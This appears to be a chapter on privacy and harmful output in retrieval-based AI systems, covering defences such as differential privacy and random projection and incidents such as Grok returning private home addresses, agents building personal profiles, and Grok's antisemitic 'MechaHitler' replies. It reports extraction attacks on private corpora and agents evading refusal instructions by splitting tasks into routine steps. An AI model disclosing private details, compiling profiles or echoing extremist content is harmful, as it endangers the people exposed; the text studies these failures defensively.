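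### Blocking long copies and capping questions

Software can also check the answer as the model writes it. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested one such method, MemFree, in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*. With MemFree, the operator lists the texts that the system must not repeat. Before the model adds each word, the software checks whether that word would complete a run of *n* words found in those texts. If so, the model has to use its next choice. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, has a related filter that compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with public code, and hides any close match.

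In the two cases that *CopyBench* (2024) reports, MemFree cut literal copying by 87% and 100%, while the benchmark's measures of usefulness changed by at most 2%. Non-literal copying hardly changed, with differences between −4% and +5%. *SCOPE* (2025) likewise notes that paraphrases and minor edits get past the filter. Wei and colleagues also tested MemFree on retrieved news articles and book chapters, and found that it reduced copying but didn't fully prevent it.

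All three studies are about copyright, which doesn't protect facts, so rewording is often enough. In a private corpus, the facts themselves are usually secret. "Anna Lind has hepatitis C" has only five words, so it would pass a filter that looks for copied runs of ten. A filter for much shorter runs would block ordinary phrases, and forcing the reader model to use its second-choice word could turn a correct dose into a wrong one. A copying filter is therefore most useful against someone trying to copy the corpus in bulk.

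Instructing the reader not to reveal private text is easy but has had modest results. Wei and colleagues found that such instructions reduced copying somewhat, while *CopyBench* found no reduction. Qi and colleagues include another option in their benchmark, in which a language model judges each question before the search and rejects those that seem intended to extract text. This is suited to blunt demands for copies, but like the similarity limit, it has little evidence to act on when the question looks ordinary.

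The remaining option is to cap the number of questions. In *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection*, Yao, Rabbani and Li (2026) tested extraction methods that could ask up to 200 questions, each building on earlier answers. One published method recovered 60% of the targeted pieces of text from an unprotected kNN language model, and another recovered 75%. A piece was up to 1,500 words long and counted as recovered if more than 1,200 of them matched. The corpus was public encyclopaedia text, and the same methods recovered 30% and 37% from the language model alone, so the model may have already memorised roughly half of the recovered text. Even if it had, a limit of 200 questions is too high.

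Zeng and colleagues' 250 broad medical requests to GPT-3.5 drew out 106 texts, or about 0.42 each. At that rate, a tighter cap of 20 questions a day would let somebody collect roughly eight texts a day and 3,000 a year, though the pace would slow as the same dialogues came up again. The cap doesn't reduce the quality of any answer, but people who reach it get no more answers that day. None of these studies measured how many honest users that would affect. Patients probably ask a few questions a month, so the clinic could set a low cap for them, but its own staff would soon reach it. Caps also work only if the operator can tell users apart, which a public website often can't.

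### Learning whether a record is there

An answer can expose someone without copying any of their record. If a corpus covers only people treated for addiction, anyone who learns that it contains a person's record also learns that the person was treated. Researchers call working out whether a record is in the corpus membership inference. The usual sign that a record is present is that the system answers detailed questions about it more accurately than it could without it.

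Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Private-RAG*, tested whether repeated questions could reveal that a record was in a corpus of about 200,000 medical conversations, using 30 questions per record. They measured AUC, the chance that the method gives a higher score to a record in the corpus than to one outside it. The unprotected system gave an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This is a weak signal on average, but a few people with unusual histories could still be easy to detect.

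Zhang (2026) raises a further doubt in *From One Query to Many*, a survey of privacy guarantees for these systems. The absent records in such tests come from a different population, so a method may partly separate present from absent records by subject matter. Zhang also co-wrote *Private-RAG*, which makes the criticism more credible.

Limits on copying don't hide whether a record is in the corpus, because a correct answer that paraphrases the record reveals its presence just as well as one that quotes it. To hide its presence, the system has to give nearly the same answers whether or not the record is there.

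### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns that requirement into a mathematical guarantee. Take two corpora, *D* and *D′*, that differ in a single record. A system *M*, which must involve some randomness, is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible answers,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

*ε* is the privacy budget, and a smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. *δ* is a small allowance for failure. Suppose that, without Anna Lind's record, the clinic's system would mention a certain rare drug in 1% of its answers to a question. If *ε* is 1, adding the record can raise this to at most 2.7%, plus *δ*, because *e* is about 2.7. If *ε* is 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so the inequality allows the system to mention the drug in every answer.

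The guarantee holds however clever the person asking is and whatever they already know. But if only one record contains the answer to a question, a system with a small *ε* can't reliably give that answer, because it would have to answer almost identically without the record. The method therefore suits questions about what many patients have in common, but it would be useless for finding the caretaker's phone number in the library.

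Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a way of producing such answers, called DP-KSA, in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, from February. It relies on the fact that a few keywords are enough to answer many factual questions. It works like this:

1. The retriever finds the 80 passages that best match the question.
2. The reader writes 80 separate answers, each from the question and one passage.
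3. The software counts how many of the 80 answers contain each word. For a question about back pain, "ibuprofen" might appear in 61, "rest" in 58 and "codeine" in 12.
4. It looks for a large drop in the sorted counts, adding random noise to the choice, and proposes to keep the words above the drop. Here that would be "ibuprofen" and "rest", because the next word is 46 answers behind.
5. It checks, again with noise, that the drop is greater than 2. If the check fails, it keeps no words.
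6. The reader gets the original question and the surviving keywords, without any passages, and writes the answer that the user sees.

Counting protects privacy because changing one record changes at most one of the 80 answers. Each count therefore moves by at most 1, and the gap between two counts by at most 2. If the gap is larger than 2, no single record could have changed which words had the highest counts. A patient's name that appears in one passage gets a count of 1 and has almost no chance of becoming a keyword. The last step uses only the keywords, so it adds no further privacy loss.

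Tang and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 8, with *δ* at 0.0001, on 100 questions from each of two standard sets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. On Natural Questions, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 21.67 without retrieval, 22.55 with a budget of 2, and 25.18 with a budget of 8. On TriviaQA, the same model scored 55.12 without retrieval and 56.92 with a budget of 5. At a budget of 1, results on Natural Questions were no better than without retrieval, and sometimes worse, because the check in step 5 failed more often.

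The gains are small, and with only 100 questions, a one-point difference could easily be chance. Larger readers did better, and one with 32 billion parameters and a budget of 3 came close to ordinary unprotected retrieval. However, the corpus was Wikipedia, and most of the correct answers were one to four tokens long. Advice to a patient is longer and depends on how the words fit together, so keywords may work less well for it. The system must also run the reader 81 times for every question.

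### What a hundred answers cost

A budget of 1 applies to one answer. If a system gives many answers from the same corpus, the basic rule is to add up their budgets. For 100 answers at *ε* = 1,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}}\le\sum_{t=1}^{100}1=100,\qquad e^{100}\approx 2.7\times10^{43}$$

A limit that allows one probability to be 10⁴³ times another guarantees almost nothing. The failure allowance also grows, from 0.0001 to 0.01. Zhang calculates that even the tightest possible accounting for such answers in general would lower the total only to about 83.5. The actual leak may be far smaller than the bound allows, but an operator who counts on that is relying on experience with the system instead of a proof.

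The total can be even higher for an individual, because these guarantees usually protect one document at a time. If a patient has 20 documents in the corpus and the document-level budget is 10, the general bound for the patient is 200. An operator could merge each patient's documents into one, but this changes what the retriever finds and the text passed to the reader.

Showing sources cancels the guarantee. Many systems list the retrieved passages under the answer so that users can check it. The probability of displaying a record that isn't in the corpus is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by any power of *e*. The inequality therefore holds only if *δ* is at least the probability of displaying the record when it is in the corpus. If the system always displays what it retrieves, *δ* has to be 1, which makes the inequality true whatever the system reveals. The clinic would have to choose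 between letting patients check an answer against its sources and giving other patients this protection.

Newer methods use less of the privacy budget by counting each question only against the records it uses. In Wu and colleagues' MURAG, every document starts with its own budget. For each question, the system considers only the documents whose match with the question exceeds a fixed threshold, and deducts from the budget of each. A document that has used up its budget is excluded from all later searches. Each document's total privacy loss therefore can't exceed the number of deductions allowed times the loss from one answer, however many questions people ask.

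In the main experiments, the system could use each document for only one question. With a total budget of 10, it answered 100 questions and usually did better than the same reader without retrieval. A comparable system that simply added up the budget used by each answer needed a total of more than 1,000. On the medical conversations, a budget of 10 also lowered the membership test's AUC from about 0.6 to about 0.5.

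The drawback is that the most useful documents disappear first. If a fraction *p* of questions charge a document, and each document can serve once, the chance that it is still available for question number *t* is

$$(1-p)^{t-1}$$

A document that matches 1% of questions has an even chance of lasting about 70 questions, while one that matches a quarter of them will probably be retired after three. Retiring documents did little harm with unrelated trivia questions, where most documents came up only once or twice. The clinic's patients would ask about the same few complaints repeatedly, and by the second week the system might have retired most of its documents on back pain. Letting each document serve five questions eases the problem but multiplies the total privacy budget by five. A variant called MURAG-ADA uses part of the budget to choose a separate threshold for each question, so that fewer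 documents lose a use needlessly, and it did better on related questions. The operator can also reuse old answers as source material without further privacy loss.

A system can also use its whole privacy budget once, to generate a synthetic corpus, and then answer any number of questions from that corpus. Unlike SAGE, this approach provides a formal privacy guarantee.

A total budget of 10 is much better than 1,000 but still a loose guarantee. The inequality would allow a membership test with an AUC of 0.99995, compared with 0.73 at a budget of 1. The measured 0.5 is therefore evidence of how the method behaved on those conversations and doesn't follow from the budget. Zhang found no argument in these papers that 10 is safe for any real use. Researchers seem to have settled on it because the methods start to outperform using no corpus at roughly that level.

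### What random projection protects

Yao and colleagues argue that an operator may not need a formal guarantee. In October 2026 they proposed a much simpler method, which multiplies the embeddings of all passages and questions by the same matrix of random numbers that the operator keeps secret. This shortens the embeddings, for example from 2,048 numbers to 100. Such a projection roughly preserves the distances between embeddings (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so the retriever should still find relevant passages.

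One test used web text and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It consisted of 5,000 attempts to extract stored text, each repeated ten times. The baseline was an earlier differentially private method from 2024, which chooses each word of the answer by a vote across groups of passages.

| Protection | Attempts that drew out similar text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 358 | 2.83 |
| Voting, budget of 1 per answer | 0 | 5.73 |
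| Voting, budget of 10 per answer | 79 | 4.65 |
| Voting, budget of 20 per answer | 203 | 4.12 |
| Random projection | 23 | 2.96 |

Projection reduced the number of leaked identifiers on the Enron emails from 217 to 3. On European court records, it reduced leakage from 21% to 2% with one reader, whose F1 score fell from 97 to 95. With a smaller reader, the protection was similar, but F1 fell from 97 to 67. Projection added almost nothing to the running time, whereas the voting method took about 30 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

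These results are striking, but it is hard to see why the method should protect answers. It changes only the embeddings used for ranking, not the stored text, so once the retriever has chosen a passage, the reader gets the original words, including names. The new embeddings might be less useful to a thief who copied the index, but this is untested because the study excluded attempts to turn embeddings back into text.

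The researchers think projection slightly disturbs the ranking, so that a similar but less sensitive item can replace the top match. This makes some sense for a kNN language model, which retrieves single words. But in an ordinary system, the replacement is another whole passage, perhaps another patient's record.

Close matches swap places far more often than distant ones. If the best passage has a similarity *ρ₁* to the question and another has *ρ₂*, a simplified version of the researchers' own formula gives the chance that the second overtakes the first after projection to *m* numbers:

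$$\Pr(\text{overtakes})\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\tanh^{-1}\rho_2-\tanh^{-1}\rho_1}{\sqrt{2/(m-3)}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *m* = 100 and a best match of 0.80, a passage at 0.78 overtakes the best match about 36% of the time, and one at 0.60 about 0.2%. The requests in the email test were general phrases that many emails match about equally well, and projection changes the ranking most when matches are that close. A question that names Anna Lind and her illness would probably match her record much better than any other, so the search would still find it.

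Some of the findings are also hard to reconcile. Projection cut the success rate of an exam-style membership test on the court records from 99.6% to 0.7%. But such a test succeeds when the system answers questions about a record correctly, and the system supposedly still did that nearly as well as before. With projection, the methods that were allowed 200 questions recovered 3% and 0% of the targeted text. They recovered 30% and 37% from the language model with no corpus, so hiding the corpus can't account for the difference.

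In one example, the system was asked which of two film directors was born first. Without protection, it repeated stored text that included a correct birth date. With projection, it gave wrong dates for both, off by six and fifteen years. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the true dates stayed hidden and the model still got the order right. It seems more likely that the reader guessed without using the stored dates. The answer also gave the user false information about two people.

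An operator considering random projection can check whether people's records still reach the reader by asking about 50 people by name, with and without the projection. This test doesn't require an attack.

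## Answering questions about people from the open web

Asking about people by name is a way to test a system that retrieves from a private corpus, but it is ordinary use on the open web. People look up a new colleague, a landlord or someone they are meeting for a date, and a system with web search writes an answer from whatever pages mention the name. Access lists don't help, because the operator has no control over who reads other people's websites, and differential privacy can't hide a page that anyone can open in a browser.

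### How scattered facts become a profile

Suppose someone asks about Maria Voss, a library caretaker. The library's newsletter once thanked her for ten years of opening the building at six in the morning. A running club lists her in its Tuesday evening group, and a primary school's photo caption names her as a pupil's mother. Few people read any of these pages, and probably nobody has read all three. But each contains her name, so the retriever ranks them all highly for a question about her, and the reader model combines them into one paragraph that reveals when she starts work, an evening when she is out and where her child goes to school.

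Every fact in the paragraph was already public, but a stranger who wanted to frighten her would find it far more useful than any of the pages. In Nissenbaum's terms, the information has a new recipient, and the terms on which the club and the school shared it have changed.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, divide what a system can learn about a person into three levels: details that a page states outright, details that a reader can infer from a single text, and conclusions that require combining several sources. They asked 60 people how invasive it would feel for a stranger to have each kind of information, and the ratings rose with each level. The same people disagreed widely about whether looking into public information invades anyone's privacy at all. These findings are compatible, because someone can accept that anybody may read any one page about them and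 still object to a stranger combining those pages into a profile.

One volunteer in the study had posted about cafés and restaurants in two cities. No single post was sensitive, but an automated agent used their times and places to work out the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and the volunteer's approximate wealth. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed that all of it was correct.

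People often have no say in what others publish about them. Chen and colleagues describe a Chinese student's complaint that university publicity posts gave prizewinners' names, subjects, classes and photographs, even when a student objected. The complaint drew more than 13,000 likes and 2,159 comments, many from people who felt helpless about the same thing. The university wanted to celebrate its students and presumably didn't foresee that a search tool could find any of them years later from a name and a region.

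A profile can also combine two people if the retriever returns passages about different people with the same name and the reader writes about them as one. Fabbretti (2026), in *La IA de Google acusó a un médico de un delito*, reports that Google's AI search told users that a German doctor had sexually harassed a secretary, lost his job and received a suspended prison sentence. None of this was true of the doctor, and someone else had committed the offence. A German court held Google responsible for the answer. Ordinary search results might have listed the same pages, but users could have noticed that they concerned two people.

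### Home addresses from Grok

*Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Harrison Dupré, December 2025) reports a test of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Journalists at the technology site Futurism gave its free web version the names of 33 people who were not public figures and asked for their addresses. Grok immediately returned a correct current home address for ten of them, an outdated home address for seven, and a correct workplace address for four. It refused outright once. In a dozen cases it gave addresses and other details for the wrong people, often as a list of people with similar names.

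These counts add up to 34, so they overlap. They also leave out much of what Grok disclosed. The journalists asked only for addresses, but the answers often included current phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses.

Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with so few names the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of

$$\frac{0.303+\frac{1.96^2}{66}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.303\times0.697}{33}+\frac{1.96^2}{4\times33^2}}}{1+\frac{1.96^2}{33}}\approx 0.17\ \text{to}\ 0.47$$

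or about 17% to 47%. Even this range assumes that the 33 names were a random sample of private individuals. Harrison Dupré doesn't say how Futurism chose them, and the journalists needed some way to check the addresses, so they may have picked people they knew. The test is much better evidence that Grok readily gave out home addresses than it is of how often it would do so for the public at large.

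OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude declined comparably simple requests and cited privacy. According to Harrison Dupré, xAI promised filters against harmful requests in Grok's published safety documentation but did not list requests for personal information among them. xAI's terms of service forbade users from violating anyone's privacy, but that rule relies on the person asking to comply, even if that person is a stalker.

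### Why data brokers matter

Some of the home addresses came from data brokers, companies that collect and sell information about people. In *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, Sherman (2026) points out that Futurism's screenshots of Grok's answers show a broker listed as the source of at least some of them. The screenshots don't show how many of the ten correct addresses came from brokers, and others could have come from old personal websites and social media pages.

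Sherman is most concerned about brokers that copy public records, link them to named people and sell the result online, often for a few dollars and with little check on the buyer. Abusers have used these brokers for decades to find people they went on to stalk, assault or kill. Most of this violence is against women. More recently, people planning attacks on public servants have also used brokers.

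Sherman, like Nissenbaum on court records, rejects the defence that a broker's records were already public, because the broker spares the buyer a trip to a government office. The buyer can search from anywhere in the country, often with just a name and an approximate age. A chatbot saves even more work. Harrison Dupré notes that broker sites are crowded and hard to read, and that Grok was good at sorting through them and checking what it found against social media, employers' pages and school records.

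Sherman also asked four other chatbots for "someone's home address". All four refused, at least at first, but this was an easy test because the request didn't name anyone they could look up. When Sherman asked where else to find an address, Gemini and ChatGPT described the kinds of places that hold addresses. Gemini named broker sites immediately, while ChatGPT named them only after another question. Both warned against stalking and harassment, which would be unlikely to deter someone already set on either.

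### What it costs to profile someone

Futurism asked one question per person, while Chen and colleagues measured how much an agent can find if it keeps searching. They randomly chose 30 people from the first authors at a recent computer science conference and obtained their consent by email. The agent started with only each person's name and main affiliation, and two annotators checked what it collected. For comparison, the researchers ran ordinary chatbots and had three doctoral students do the same job by hand. Multiplying the number of facts by the share that were correct gives a rough count of true facts per person.

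| Method | Facts found per person | Share correct | Correct facts, approximately | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 7.6 | 71% | 5 | 13 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search and reasoning | 9.2 | 92% | 9 | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 65 | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 80 | 14 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 89 | 21 minutes |
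| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 15 | 18 minutes |

The gap between the agent and the students may be partly due to how facts were counted. The researchers split the agent's findings into the smallest facts they could verify, whereas people taking notes tend to leave out the obvious ones. But this is unlikely to account for a fivefold or sixfold difference.

A profile cost less than $3 with Gemini. At that price, profiling all 200 employees of a firm would cost under $600, and the students would have needed about 60 hours to do the same work. Scholars are easy to profile because universities and publishers put so much about them online, so Chen and colleagues regard their results as a likely upper bound.

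They therefore repeated the test on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed that 92% were correct. The method therefore works on other people too, though it found roughly a fifth fewer correct facts than it did about the computer scientists with the same model. Three-quarters of the volunteers saw something that had gone online without their consent. The models in both tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones can probably find more.

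At 92% accuracy, a profile of 68 facts contains about five false statements. Readers can't tell which ones are false, and the person described may never learn that the profile exists.

The study also recorded how often ordinary chatbots declined to answer. Most of them became far more willing once they could search the web.

| Model | Refusals without search | Refusals with search | Refusals with search and reasoning |
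|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | – |

Chen and colleagues take this to mean that commercial systems lack a safeguard against such requests. That seems right for the columns with search, but the first column, without search, may overstate how cautious the models were. A model without search has almost no information about an early-career researcher, so it may have refused some requests for that reason. When the models did answer without search, nearly all the details they gave were wrong. GPT-4o gave about four details per person, and none were correct.

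Google's Deep Research product, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused all 30 requests, but the same model refused only one when it ran inside the researchers' agent. A company can evidently make a search product decline to profile people, but developers who build on the same model don't get that protection.

### Retrieved, memorised or invented

When a chatbot gives out somebody's phone number, it may have retrieved the number, memorised it in training or made it up. The operator needs to know which, because blocking a web page helps only if the number was retrieved.

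Operators can often tell from their logs where a number in an answer came from. If it appears in a passage the model received, retrieval is the obvious explanation. An outsider can look for the number in the sources that the answer cites, then repeat the question several times with search on and several times with it off. A number that appears only with search on probably came from retrieval, while one that keeps appearing with search off is either memorised or invented. Many models refuse more often without search, so the comparison should include only the runs in which the model answers.

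It is harder to tell whether a model memorized a phone number or made it up. If the number belongs to the person named, the model is very unlikely to have guessed it. If it belongs to someone unconnected with the question, the model may have made it up, or it may be repeating an old or mistaken listing. Few outsiders can search a model's training data to find out.

In one case from May 2026, the evidence suggests that a chatbot retrieved private details rather than recalling them from training data. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, the journalist Novak (2026) describes asking five chatbots for Novak's own phone number. ChatGPT gave a number that Novak had used for many years before moving abroad, and then an old home address. Both were in a PDF of a records request that Novak had sent to an American government agency in 2016. Such an obscure document probably appeared only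 once or twice in any training data, and Mireshghallah and Li found that models rarely memorise text that appears so seldom. Novak doesn't report repeating the question with search off, so memorisation remains possible.

Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini all withheld the number, Grok even when Novak pleaded that it was a matter of life and death. In Futurism's test five months earlier, Grok gave out private details and ChatGPT refused. The requests were not identical, but an operator shouldn't assume from one good result that a model will keep withholding private details.

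The case of a Spanish engineer called Fernando is much less clear. In *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA*, Pérez Colomé (2026) reports that in August an angry customer of an online pharmacy wrote to Fernando demanding a refund, then sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave his mobile number as the pharmacy's. By October he had received at least eight messages and calls from strangers. Some wanted a used mountain bike, a car wash or an order of mangoes, and a Russian cook looking for work had got the number from ChatGPT. Most of the other cases Fernando could trace came from Gemini Flash.

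The mistake exposed the callers too. One woman, whose WhatsApp profile showed her name and photograph, wrote to him about a gynaecological treatment because she thought she had reached a clinic.

*ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports two possible explanations for why the chatbots give out Fernando's mobile number by mistake. The AI safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks they may be retrieving it from pages that associate it with businesses. Fernando has had the number only since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may generate it without any such record, because they produce some sequences of digits more often than others.

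Pure chance can't explain the repetition. Spanish mobile numbers have nine digits and mostly begin with 6, which leaves 100 million possibilities. If a model chose evenly among them, two invented numbers would match about once in 100 million pairs. Both explanations give a reason why this number would be more likely than the rest.

An old listing would explain why two companies' models gave the same number, but it doesn't easily explain why they gave it for such different businesses. Hernández-Orallo's explanation does. People constantly ask chatbots for business numbers, so if models produce certain digits more often than others, whoever has those digits as their phone number will get the calls. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that Google also suggested the number was made up, and that an ordinary search for it found nothing.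 The search result makes a current web page a less likely source, but an old page could have disappeared from search after a model had learned from it, so the cause remains unknown.

Novak mentions a similar case in which a software developer in Israel started getting customer-service calls after Gemini gave out his number. We can't tell from such stories how common the problem is. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes continuing research by the doctoral student Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. Their work may eventually give a better idea of how common it is.

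### Comparing the safeguards

An operator can filter the sources, restrict the kinds of questions the system will answer, or filter the finished text. Only some of these measures also work on details that the model has memorised or invented.

| Safeguard | Effect on retrieved details | Effect on memorised or invented details | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing private contact details | Blocks them when the refusal holds | The same | Some people can't reach someone for a good reason |
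| Excluding broker sites | Removes one source | None | Few useful answers lost |
| Answering only about public roles | Leaves out home and family | The same | Some matters of public interest lost |
| Suppression list | Blocks listed details | Blocks listed details | Protects only people on the list |

Refusing to give private contact details is the most direct protection, and it works best as a check on the finished answer. Instructing the model to refuse is less dependable. Chen and colleagues added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks and measured refusals at four stages of their agent's work. The refusal rate was zero in every case except one, where GPT-4o refused about 7% of the time. An agent breaks the job into steps, such as extracting facts from a page, that each look like routine document work. A check on the finished answer covers what those steps produced.

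Software can find phone numbers and email addresses easily, but deciding which ones are private is hard. For businesses, the operator could allow a number only if it appears in a retrieved passage from the business's own website. That rule would probably have spared Fernando, whether the models had invented his number or taken it from an old directory, but it would also keep the system from giving out the numbers of small firms that have no website. Sherman's follow-up questions also show that when a system refuses to give out private information, it needs to refuse to say where else to look.

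Few ordinary questions depend on broker sites, so the operator can exclude them with little effect on other answers. It can add them to its blocklist and remove their pages before the reader sees them. It's uncertain how much this would help, since brokers can open new sites, and the block wouldn't have stopped ChatGPT from finding Novak's records request. The operator could measure the effect by repeating a test like Futurism's on volunteers, with and without the block.

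A system that separates public roles from private life answers questions about what people do in an official or professional capacity and leaves out the rest. It would report how a councillor voted but not where the councillor's children go to school. For Maria Voss, it could say only that she is the library's caretaker. This is the only one of the four approaches that deals directly with aggregation, because it leaves out family, home and daily routine even when the answer would contain no address or phone number.

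It isn't always easy to decide which personal details an answer should include. A councillor's home address, for example, is relevant if the law requires councillors to live in the district. The operator could add a rule that the answer may state only information about the person found in a single source, which would rule out inferences like the volunteer's commute. A determined user could still ask for each fact separately and combine them.

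A suppression list contains details that the system must never give out. Before showing an answer, the system compares it with the list and removes any match. If Fernando's number were on Google's and OpenAI's lists, neither company would have to find out where the number came from. Petrini notes that European data-protection law lets Fernando ask both companies to remove it.

Blocking a phone number or an address is safer than blocking a name. A block on "Matt Novak" would affect every Matt Novak, and ChatGPT gave the journalist of that name the number of a different Matt Novak in Los Angeles. A list of numbers and addresses still has to be updated when people move, and it won't stop a profile that contains neither.

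The list is dangerous if stolen, because it may include people hiding from a violent partner. Operators often store its entries as hashes, codes computed from the original text, so that nobody can read them directly. Hashing alone doesn't protect phone numbers, because there are only 100 million possible Spanish mobile numbers and a thief could compute the code for each one and look for matches. The operator should mix a secret key into the calculation and store the key separately from the list.

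Suppression lists also depend on people knowing they need to be on one. Harrison Dupré observes that many people don't realise their address is online. Those who do must give the operator the detail they want to hide and prove that it is theirs.

Publishers can reduce the personal information that agents can gather. Chen and colleagues suggest using initials in award announcements where the full name isn't needed, and stripping hidden data from files before posting them. Of the 49 images their agent collected, seven still carried such data, in some cases including a location. They also tested a defence that people could use themselves, which was to plant misleading instructions in personal web pages to confuse the agent, but it almost never worked.

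### Good reasons for looking someone up

A system that refuses all requests for contact details or information about people is less useful. A journalist may need to reach a witness, a tenant may want to check a landlord before paying a deposit, and most people who ask for a phone number just want to call a shop. The information may also be easy to find without the system. Novak recalls that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's numbers and addresses to every home, and people saw nothing unusual in it. On this view, privacy norms have changed, and a chatbot that finds an address is only doing what the phone book did.

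The phone book covered only one city, though, and it didn't list people's relatives, employers and daily habits. Many legitimate requests also don't require private details. The people who contacted Fernando were looking for businesses, and stricter rules about sources would have served them better than a system that gives out any number it can produce. In Novak's test, Gemini took a good middle course by withholding the phone number but offering two email addresses that the journalist had chosen to publish.

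A tenant asking about a landlord already knows the flat's address, but needs to know whether the person asking for the deposit owns it, and perhaps whether the owner has a record of housing violations. The system can help with both without revealing where the landlord lives. Questions about sole traders who work from home are harder to handle, because their business address is also their home address. A reasonable rule is to repeat what these traders publish for customers and not add details from other sources.

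Journalism is the strongest case for wider access, because some stories depend on knowing where an official lives or on finding someone who doesn't want attention. But a public chatbot can't tell a reporter from a stalker who claims to be one, or check whether a request is really urgent. An operator that wants to serve reporters could give them a separate service with verified accounts and a record of each search. When users are anonymous, a refusal usually just delays an honest person, while giving a home address to the wrong person can put somebody's life at risk.

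## Keeping the reader from producing harmful answers

Besides withholding private details such as home addresses, operators need to limit hateful and dangerous answers, which can arise in three ways. The reader model may repeat a toxic passage as fact, such as an abusive forum post saying that the library's evening language class attracts the wrong sort of person. It may copy the post's tone and insult the students. Or it may put a harmless passage to harmful use, for example by rewriting a leaflet that warns about doorstep scams as a script for running one. Removing the forum post from the library's corpus would prevent the insults but wouldn't stop anyone from misusing the leaflet.

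### Claims about race and IQ in AI search

In October 2024, WIRED reported that AI search tools from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity were repeating discredited research that claims white people are genetically superior. Patrik Hermansson of Hope Not Hate, a British anti-racism group, had noticed the problem while investigating the revival of "race science". According to People of Color in Tech's *Google, Microsoft, Perplexity AI Search Results Promote Debunked Racist Research* (2024), the problem appeared in searches for the average IQ scores of nations. The tools drew on figures compiled by the psychologist Richard Lynn.

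Scientific American's *Silicon Valley Is Reviving the Discredited and Discriminatory Idea of ‘Race Science’*, an opinion article by the scientist David Robert Grimes, explains why such figures don't measure inherited ability. Kenya's average rose by 26.3 points between 1984 and 1998 as nutrition, health and parents' literacy improved, far too fast for genetic change. Hope Not Hate's *What is race science?* (2024) adds that race is not a meaningful genetic category, and that scientific racists use supposed differences in intelligence to argue for segregation.

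A toxicity filter would probably pass these national IQ averages, because the table contains no slurs or threats. A good retriever may well rank the table first, since it matches a question about a country's IQ better than an article explaining why the number is unreliable. If the answer omits who compiled the number, the user loses the main clue that something is wrong with it.

Google responded that some queries may not have much high-quality web content to link to. That is plausible here, but a system that finds only bad sources can reply that it found no reliable figure.

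It is unclear whether the tools have improved since. *ADL's Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), an Anti-Defamation League study of more than 25,000 chats with six models, reports large differences in how well the models countered antisemitic and extremist content. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. Poor sourcing evidently remains common, but neither test covered national IQ figures. An operator can check its own system in a few minutes by asking it for the average IQ of several countries.

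### Grok's extremist replies on X

On 8 July 2025, Grok, which answers users' posts on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In an apology reproduced in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed outdated code in an update that was active for 16 hours. xAI said the code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

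The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a longer part of the explanation. xAI experimented with Grok's instructions to find the ones responsible. Those instructions were to not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

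The posts in a thread have the same role here as retrieved passages, since both are other people's text that the software gives the model. Many builders of customer-service systems might write an instruction to match the user's tone, which does no harm as long as everyone is polite.

Only xAI could run these experiments, so outsiders have to take its account largely on trust. Its claim that the fault was independent of the underlying language model is hard to accept, because the model still wrote praise of Hitler, and another model might have refused under the same instructions. Musk himself attributed the fault to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". CBS News reports that Grok several times acknowledged an error and then went back to making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation, so an apology written by the model doesn't show that anyone has fixed the fault.

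xAI removed the old code and, according to a statement quoted by PolitiFact, took action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like a check on the finished answer, but xAI didn't reply when PolitiFact asked what it was doing.

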